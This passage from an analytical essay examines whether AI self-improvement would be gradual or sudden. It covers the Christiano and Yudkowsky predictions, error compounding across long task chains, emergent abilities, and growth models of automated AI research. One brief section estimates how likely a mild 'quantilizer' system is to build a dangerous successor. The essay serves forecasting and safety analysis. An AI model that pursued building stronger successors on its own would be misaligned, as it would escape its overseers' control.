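Both of them also returned to human evolution. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky's first response to the claim that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability was that he didn't see how this explained away how quickly early humans acquired it. Evolution adds genes slowly, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small change to an ape's brain must produce very general intelligence. AI developers might come across a similar change.

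Christiano thinks the difference between chimpanzees and humans is mostly one of brain size or number of neurons. In work with colleagues, he argued that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared, and that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals. If so, the acceleration started well before the supposed threshold. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, are not as intelligent as we are, and concluded that better mental algorithms must come first. Both accounts allow for gradual preparation followed by fast change. The argument depends on how much ability each small change to the brain added, and neither of them had a measure of this.

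### The 2022 predictions

Christiano ended his reply to Soares and Bensinger with predictions, and invited MIRI to make its own about the next five years. Soares preferred to predict how particular trained systems would do on particular tasks, so there is no list from MIRI to compare with Christiano's.

Christiano expected AI systems to improve AI much as people do, by programming and doing research, but more clumsily, trying many things and taking small steps. This prediction has held up well. AIDE² tried 99 changes to find seven improvements, and the agents in PostTrainBench do the kind of work human engineers do.

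He also expected AI's usefulness to rise along fairly smooth trends, with no odd behavior near a critical threshold. The scores of successive Claude models on PostTrainBench fit this. Mathematics fits less well, since AI went from solving competition problems in 2025 to proving famous conjectures in 2026. That rise was at least extremely steep, and nobody has a good enough measure of mathematical ability to show whether it was smooth.

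Christiano thought that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median guess was about a trillion. Leading AI companies have annual sales in the tens of billions of dollars, and customers usually get more value than they pay for, so hundreds of billions in value is plausible. The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic has measured a speed-up in its own research, but one company's figure isn't enough to tell when the pace of the whole field doubles.

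Christiano correctly predicted that large laboratories would build the most powerful systems. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, describes two or perhaps three laboratories pulling ahead because they have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Christiano also said that a single innovation might cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. Laboratories publish too little about their methods for outsiders to check this estimate.

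He expected, with only about 50% confidence, that most progress would come from larger models, better training data and objectives, steady design improvements, and cleverer ways to combine models into teams. This describes fairly well how developers built the systems of late 2026.

These successes are only weak evidence against a threshold. Yudkowsky could accept most of the list, because growth can look steady until a sudden explosion. But the two did disagree about investment. In 2021 Christiano expected trillions of dollars to flow into AI before anything like an explosion, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI chips and data centers, which is much closer to what Christiano expected.

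Christiano made mistakes too. In 2021 he predicted that competitors would erode the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips, but Nvidia kept its lead. This is weak evidence against his argument, which relies on competition to close gaps quickly. A few months later, he and Yudkowsky bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win was slightly more likely than Christiano did, and Yudkowsky won the bet.

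Christiano also seems to have become less confident that takeoff will be slow by his own definition, which is based on world output. In 2022 he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%. But he could have lowered the figure because he expects AI to improve too fast for the economy to keep up, while still expecting AI to take over research gradually.

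## How smooth improvement can produce a sudden ability

A skill can improve steadily while its usefulness changes suddenly. Yudkowsky's example is a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations but is almost worthless. The same could happen with AI systems building successors, since one mistake or one missing skill can ruin a large project.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the project with probability p^100. That is 0.6% at 95% reliability per step, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Raising per-step reliability by about five percentage points therefore takes the system from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

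Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task a system can complete. With a success rate of s, the number of steps is

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

If steps succeed independently and a single error fails the task, a system that gets 95% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At the same success rate, the length rises to 69 steps with 99% reliability and 693 with 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. A system whose accuracy on single steps seems to have levelled off may therefore still be improving quickly at long tasks.

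The change looks less sudden if we count errors. Going from 95% to 99.9% reliability per step means cutting errors to a fiftieth, which takes between five and six halvings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the length of task leading systems complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If each doubling reflects a halving of errors, the success rate takes a little over three years to rise from 0.6% to 90%, so the threshold is sharp in reliability per step but not especially sharp in calendar time.

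Sinha and colleagues tested models on long chains of steps using a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

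Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. In a test with many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Both models date from 2025. The researchers acknowledge that doing well at such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long real projects.

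Mistakes also cluster in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. In the runs with full step-by-step labels, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

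If mistakes cluster, p^100 underestimates the chance of getting 100 steps right, where p is the average reliability per step. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, but mistakes come in runs of ten. A new run then starts only about once in 200 steps, and the chance of 100 correct steps is about 60% instead of 0.6%. So how often runs of mistakes start, and the chance of recovering from them, matter more than the overall error rate.

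### Checking and retrying

Suppose a check catches nine in ten wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the system retries each rejected step until an attempt passes. A system that is 95% reliable per step becomes 99.5% reliable, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 0.6% to 59%.

How well agents correct their mistakes depends on the task. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the errors. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but had no such feedback and stayed stuck. Leading models could find the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs. A much smaller model trained for the purpose did better, and using it to choose among several attempts raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to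 78.0% on software repair.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes over a million moves with 20 disks. For each move, their system sampled answers from a small model until one answer led by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

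1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With k = 3, the system made every move correctly. The table applies the formula to a project of 100 steps.

| Reliability per step | Success with one try per step | Success with a lead of three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 0 | 0.05% |
| 80% | almost 0 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 87% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.99% |

Voting lets a much weaker system finish the project, but it doesn't remove the threshold. The chance of success still rises steeply, now between about 70% and 90% reliability. Requiring the winning answer to lead by more votes moves this rise closer to 50% reliability, below which voting favors the wrong answer.

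The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each move has one right answer, errors were largely independent, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Choosing which experiment to run next has none of these advantages. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly even on the running totals.

### How reliability falls on real tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount. This model predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. METR found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant rate after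 a new analysis suggested that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same data could come from tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, yet its average success falls only from 72% on one-hour tasks to 29% on eight-hour tasks. If the rate were the same for all tasks, success would fall to 7%. Zhao also compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models, there was some evidence against a falling rate, though it rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

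This uncertainty matters most for high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well but give task lengths for 99% success that differ by a factor of 20. Nobody can tell from such data how close a system is to completing a long project reliably.

### The last human bottleneck

A system may also be unable to finish a project because it lacks one skill entirely. Let f be the share of the work, counted in the time people used to spend on it, that AI now does in negligible time. The *speed-up factor*, meaning how many times faster the work goes than it would without AI, is

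1/(1 − f).

The work goes twice as fast when f is 50%, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Raising f from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, from 50 to 100 times the original, and automating the last 1% removes the limit.

That final jump depends on the assumption that AI's own work takes no time. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people, the factor becomes 1/(1 − f + f/10), which is 5.3 at 90%, 9.2 at 99% and 10 at 100%, so automating the last 1% hardly changes the pace. Real AI research probably lies somewhere between these cases, because AI can write code very quickly but still has to wait for training runs.

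The formula also assumes that the remaining tasks take no longer than before, but people may need extra time to check AI's output. A large gain in one kind of output can therefore mean a smaller gain overall. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. One of METR's *Notes* argues that this implies Anthropic's individual researchers are more than twice as productive, which is a much smaller gain than eightfold.

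How much AI speeds up a team depends on people moving to the tasks that remain. Suppose ten specialists each handle one stage of a steady stream of projects, and AI takes over nine stages. If the tenth specialist continues alone, the team finishes no more projects than before. If the other nine move to the tenth stage and are equally good at it, the team finishes ten times as many. If ten people at that stage get only three times as much done as one, the team finishes three times as many.

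The jump when AI takes over the last stage is larger if people gain little by moving to the stages AI can't yet do. A laboratory that relies on the rare judgment of a few researchers would see little acceleration until AI can match that judgment, and then a lot. People can make the jump smaller by redesigning projects to need less work that only people can do, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of choosing a few carefully.

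None of these factors measures what a system can do unaided. A system that does 99% of the work might make people 100 times as fast and still finish nothing without them, if the remaining 1% is essential and the system can't do it at all. If it can do that 1% badly, it may finish projects alone, but slowly or with many failures. This is close to Christiano's view that a crude AI researcher comes before a good one.

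### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

These mechanisms can make an ability look sudden even when every component improves smoothly. AI researchers have argued about whether the components do improve smoothly since 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) listed dozens of apparent exceptions. The paper called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters.

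Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. If a score counts only perfect answers, every digit of a five-digit answer must be right, just as every step of a five-step chain must succeed. Accuracy of 50% per digit then gives a score of 3%, 80% gives 33% and 95% gives 77%. A small test can also make a weak ability look absent, because a model that scores 3% will fail all the questions on a 20-question test about half the time.

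When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden gains became smooth. When the tests had more questions, even the small models scored above chance. Across a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. Wei and colleagues had already accepted that scoring could disguise gradual gains, but thought this was only part of the explanation.

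Later work supports them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on exam-style questions began to rise only once *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The probability that models gave to the right answer, which is a continuous measure, also began to rise only below that level.

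*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced some jumps in ability to changes inside small models. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of a model and the next, just as the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Transferring those attention patterns to the version saved before the jump gave it most of the ability, which is good evidence that learning them caused the jump.

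Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how both sides could be right. They trained hundreds of copies of small models to add, each from a different random starting point, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the split remained when they used a continuous measure of performance. The share of successful copies then rose fairly gradually with size. A developer who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump even though the chance of success has risen only from, say, 40% to 60%.

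These experiments show why a smooth average is weak evidence against a threshold. If many skills each arrive suddenly but at different times, their average rises smoothly. A model working unaided may need all of them at once. If it needs 20 skills and has each one independently with probability 90%, it has the full set 12% of the time. At 99%, it has the full set 82% of the time. The experiments concern narrow skills, mostly in small models, so they don't show that competence at building successors arrives in jumps.

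### The same progress on different scales

As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who agree about which systems are better may still disagree about how fast progress is. The progress of chess programs can be described equally accurately as roughly linear or exponential. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but every 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially.

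The formulas for chains of steps give another example. Suppose a system's error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year.

| Year | Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 27 | 8% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 55 | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 111 | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 221 | 73% |

All three columns describe the same system, whose reliability is levelling off while the length of task it can complete grows exponentially and its success on the project goes from almost impossible to likely within a few years.

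Progress can even look explosive. If reliability rose from 90% by two percentage points a year, task length would go from 7 steps to 8, 11, 17 and 34, then become infinite in the fifth year. Ord gives a similar example using the average time between failures. When that time becomes infinite, the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task and could still be bad at others.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

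Part of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is therefore about measurement. Whether AI's usefulness follows a smooth trend depends on how we measure usefulness, and Christiano estimated how far Go programs jumped ahead by extending a straight line in Elo points. But the choice of scale doesn't affect the order of events or the time between them, such as how many months separate the first system that doubles the pace of research from the first that can do the research unaided. It also doesn't affect whether a system can catch its own mistakes, or whether the last human tasks shrink before AI takes them over.

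All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice. Partial credit makes sense in arithmetic if an answer with four of its five digits correct is still useful. But if one fatal error in a 100-step training run leaves no working model, getting the other 99 steps right doesn't help. There can then be a real threshold for unaided work, even though every component skill improves smoothly.

For a mild system, the risk depends directly on the success rate. If one ordinary action in a hundred is an attempt to build a dangerous successor, the probability that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 creates one in a single decision is at most the success rate of an attempt. For an attempt of 100 steps with no retries, that limit rises from 0.6% to 90% as the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99.9%.

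Compounding errors would become a weaker barrier much earlier if projects were shorter. A system that is 95% reliable at each step completes a ten-step project 60% of the time, and AIDE² improved its agents through single rewrites. If short projects like these can add up to a stronger successor, the ability will arrive early and gradually, because each small improvement makes slightly longer projects feasible. But if a stronger successor requires a long project that has no value until it is finished, a system could improve for years with few successes and then start succeeding quite suddenly.

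## Growth models and the point at which progress sustains itself

Economists modeled how improvements in ordinary technology affect later ones long before anyone applied the model to AI. In the AI version, good ideas get harder to find, but better AI supplies more researchers to look for them.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a given level of performance takes half as much computing power. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress in 1995, which for AI software becomes

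dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labor, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so with λ at 0.5 it takes four times as many of them to double the output. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easiest to see in the percentage growth rate:

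(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ / A^β.

If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With β at 0.5, growth of 10% a year falls to 7% after one doubling of A and 5% after two. Keeping growth steady therefore takes more and more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

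Now suppose AI systems can do all of the research. The amount of labor they supply is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β) = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

The *feedback exponent r* determines the shape of growth. Here k is δC^λ, which sets the pace of growth and is constant if computing power is fixed. It is unrelated to the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because it adds labor, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, then r is above 1 and growth keeps speeding up. If β is larger, growth slows down but never stops.

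If we measure improvements as percentage gains, r = 1 is the criticality threshold. Over generations of equal length, each percentage gain is larger than the last when r is above 1 and smaller when r is below 1, as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%.

With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the solution for any r other than 1 is

A(t) = (1 − (r − 1)t)^(−1/(r−1)).

| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
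|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

The boundary is sharp in r but hardly visible at first. After one year, the outer columns differ by about 10%, which is much less than the uncertainty in any estimate of software efficiency. After nine years, they differ by a factor of 16 million. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when r is 1.1, and about 7% more when r is 0.9. If r drifted from 0.9 to 1.1 over several years, the growth rate would stop falling and start rising as r crossed the boundary, with no jump in A.

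The infinite value in the last row marks a *vertical asymptote*, a date by which A passes every finite level in the equation. The equation must therefore stop being accurate some time before year 10. Researchers who use such equations mostly expect something to limit A's growth before then, but they disagree about how far A would get first.

### Two quantities called r

Some of the best-known estimates use r for a different quantity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles, which is λ/β in the notation above. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, since each exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values differ away from that threshold.

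Forethought explains its version with a toy example in which one AI system writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of systems grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs, and an infinite series of doublings would fit into eight months.

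To convert Forethought's figures to the exponent in the growth equation, we also need a value for λ:

r = 1 + λ(1 − β/λ).

| λ/β | r if λ = 1 | Change in each doubling time | r if λ = 0.5 | Change in each doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 35% longer | 0.79 | 16% longer |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1.67 | 37% shorter | 1.33 | 21% shorter |

More crowding brings both paths closer to a plain exponential. Forethought's worked examples ignore crowding (λ = 1) and start with a doubling that takes a month. With λ/β at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months even though progress is fizzling. With λ/β at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the model reaches its asymptote less than three months after the start.

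Progress can therefore be fast at first even if it later fizzles. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes three days and λ/β is 0.9. Software then doubles 30 times in the first year, which is about five years' worth of progress at the pace of early 2025. The second year adds only about a year and a half's worth. In the first few months, the starting pace matters more than the threshold. That pace depends mostly on how many copies of the first fully automated researcher the available chips can run.

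### Estimates of the returns to research

We can estimate λ/β from history without waiting for AI to do the research. If software has been improving at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grew at a steady rate, the two forces must have been in balance. More effort was raising the growth rate just as fast as harder ideas were lowering it. With g_A and g_R as the two (logarithmic) growth rates, this means that λg_R = βg_A, so

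λ/β = g_A/g_R.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both rates. They assume that research effort has tripled each year, because staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. Estimates of software progress vary much more. The table shows the values of λ/β implied by these estimates and Forethought's, assuming effort tripled each year.

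| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of software development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Forethought's overall figure | 4 times | 1.3 |
| All of software development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

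These values fall on both sides of the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, reaches the same result with a more careful method, estimating returns separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is very large and the range includes that value. Ho and Whitfill also think the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very poor. Forethought interprets similar evidence more boldly, as a sign that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

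Estimates like Forethought's figure of four times a year depend heavily on judgment. One study found that the computing power needed to train a language model of given ability halved every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the price of running such a model halved every 3.6 months, but some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a halving time of six months, roughly midway between the two, which is equivalent to four times a year.

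The denominator, growth in research effort, is no more certain, because a company's headcount includes people who do no research and effort now includes AI systems as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, a given rate of software progress implies a lower λ/β. The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes unreliable when AI starts to change the pace.

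I doubt that better bookkeeping alone would settle which side of 1 the true value is on.

 Values this close to the threshold would need much more precise data than companies publish.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Research also requires experiments, which run on chips. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The growth equation leaves out this need for chips. It lets AI labor grow without limit while the number of chips stays the same, so its conclusions depend on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

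Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. The table shows research output as labor grows and experimental computing power stays at 1, using a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight.

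| Research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Upper limit | 2 | none | none |

With σ at 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the output, and the feedback weakens as labor becomes plentiful. If λ = 1 and β = 0.3, growth would accelerate strongly with labor as the only input, but with σ at 0.5 the acceleration stops once efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.3. With σ at 2, the feedback strengthens as labor grows, and nothing in the equation stops it.

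*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The method assumes that when chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift its spending a lot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If they do, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer experiments.

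This analysis starts from a point where AI can fully replace human researchers. In a comment on the work, Whitfill said that substantial self-improvement might well happen before then, and that the question is important and still open. So the estimate is relevant to how an explosion might end, but hardly at all to how much partial automation would be needed to start one.

Training the final model may create a second bottleneck. There is evidence that many past algorithmic advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. This counts against the usual assumption that capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, so that a hundredfold better algorithm is as good as a hundred times more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms don't help without more computing power. Automated researchers could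 then greatly improve algorithms and see little benefit until someone built more data centers.

They also give a reason not to extrapolate this pattern. Companies may have discovered algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, in which case the pattern reflects where people searched rather than which algorithms exist. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

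### Partial automation

The simple derivation has AI do all the research, but people will be doing some of it for a while. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks, and that tasks combine with σ = 1, so that neglecting one slows research without stopping it. If the number of people is fixed, AI's contribution to labor grows as A^f instead of A, and the exponent becomes

r = 1 + λf − β.

Growth accelerates once f is above β/λ. If λ/β is 2.1, the highest value in the table of estimates, AI needs to do only a little more than about 48% of the research. If λ/β is 1.3, AI needs to do more than about 77%. If it is 1 or below, growth doesn't accelerate even with complete automation. If every task is essential and faster work on other tasks can't make up for a slow one, partial automation gives at most a fixed speed-up, as in the bottleneck formula, whatever the value of λ/β.

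Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as growth that speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as human labor or computing power. People can still be part of the process, as long as their number does not need to grow.

Their model follows a loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces more efficient algorithms. Acceleration requires

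(λ/β) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first term is taken to be 1 and the last about 6.5. The middle term must then be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

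The paper estimates the real figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Over 16 points, that works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and speeding up people's tasks speeds up research by less, because labor is only one input to research.

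That makes "not yet" a reasonable best guess, but not a secure one. If software has been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, λ/β is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point. The average could also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They regard the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

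The loop can also run for a while and then stop. For example, training might have two necessary parts that use the same amount of computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Reducing that part's computing use to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would end. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a *growth spurt*. They expect the largest boosts in work that is easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures.

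*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. In one test, METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could achieve each further 1% improvement for about $2,500 of labor. Agents of this kind can produce a quick gain when given a new algorithm to improve, but each gain does very little to help them make the next.

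### Feedback across several sectors

AI can improve software and help design chips, and it earns money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analyzed networks of such feedback loops in a 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their result.

Two sectors that would each fizzle alone can accelerate together. Let X be the level of software and Y the level of hardware, and suppose that

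dX/dt = X^0.8 Y^0.3 and dY/dt = Y^0.8 X^0.3.

If hardware stays fixed, software grows with an exponent of 0.8, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. The same is true of hardware if software stays fixed. If both improve from the same starting level, with cross-effects of 0.3, they stay equal. Each then grows at a rate proportional to X^1.1, where X is their shared level, and both would become infinite in a finite time. With cross-effects of 0.1, the combined exponent is 0.9, and the percentage growth rate of both falls.

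The exponents for any number of sectors form a square table, with one row for each sector's growth and one column for each sector's influence. Growth accelerates if the table's largest *eigenvalue*, the single exponent that summarizes all the loops, is above 1. In the example, it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

This means that, with partial automation, no sector has to cross a threshold by itself. A modest amount of AI help with software, a little with chip design and some reinvested revenue may together be enough for progress to sustain itself. An estimate of λ/β below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. But a loop that runs through chip factories may have an exponent above 1 and still move slowly, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration.

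### Generation time

The growth equation assumes that each tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a successor can't do any research until it has been built. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out how these steps change the growth.

If gains in the r = 1.1 example feed back only once a year, A grows each year by A^1.1, using its value at the start of that year. A then reaches about 2,500 after nine years instead of ten billion, and about 7,900 after ten years instead of infinity. Growth still outruns every exponential, since the percentage gain keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite at a finite date, because a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount, can't reach infinity. A stays finite in this way for any fixed generation time and any exponent.

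An asymptote is possible only if the steps get shorter. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning theory, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI does the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, which means infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

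Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n the amount that it adds to A. There is a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum of all the T_n is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited time.
- The sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite, so that A grows without bound.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, so there is never an asymptote, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 instead, the sum is finite, and there is an asymptote even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

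These two cases also show that an asymptote is a poor measure of danger. Suppose A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year. In the case without an asymptote, A has more than 600 digits after four generations, which take just over two years. In the case with one, A reaches infinity after about a hundred years but is still only about 226 after 90 years. People would notice and care about how much A grows in the next few years.

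Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. They range from decades for a new way of making chips, through months for training a model, to seconds for rewriting a scaffold. The fastest loops cover only a small part of AI development and would probably soon stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, the doubling times would fall from two years to one year, six months, three months and six weeks, then stay at a month. Growth would then be exponential, but would still multiply speed by about 4,000 a year.

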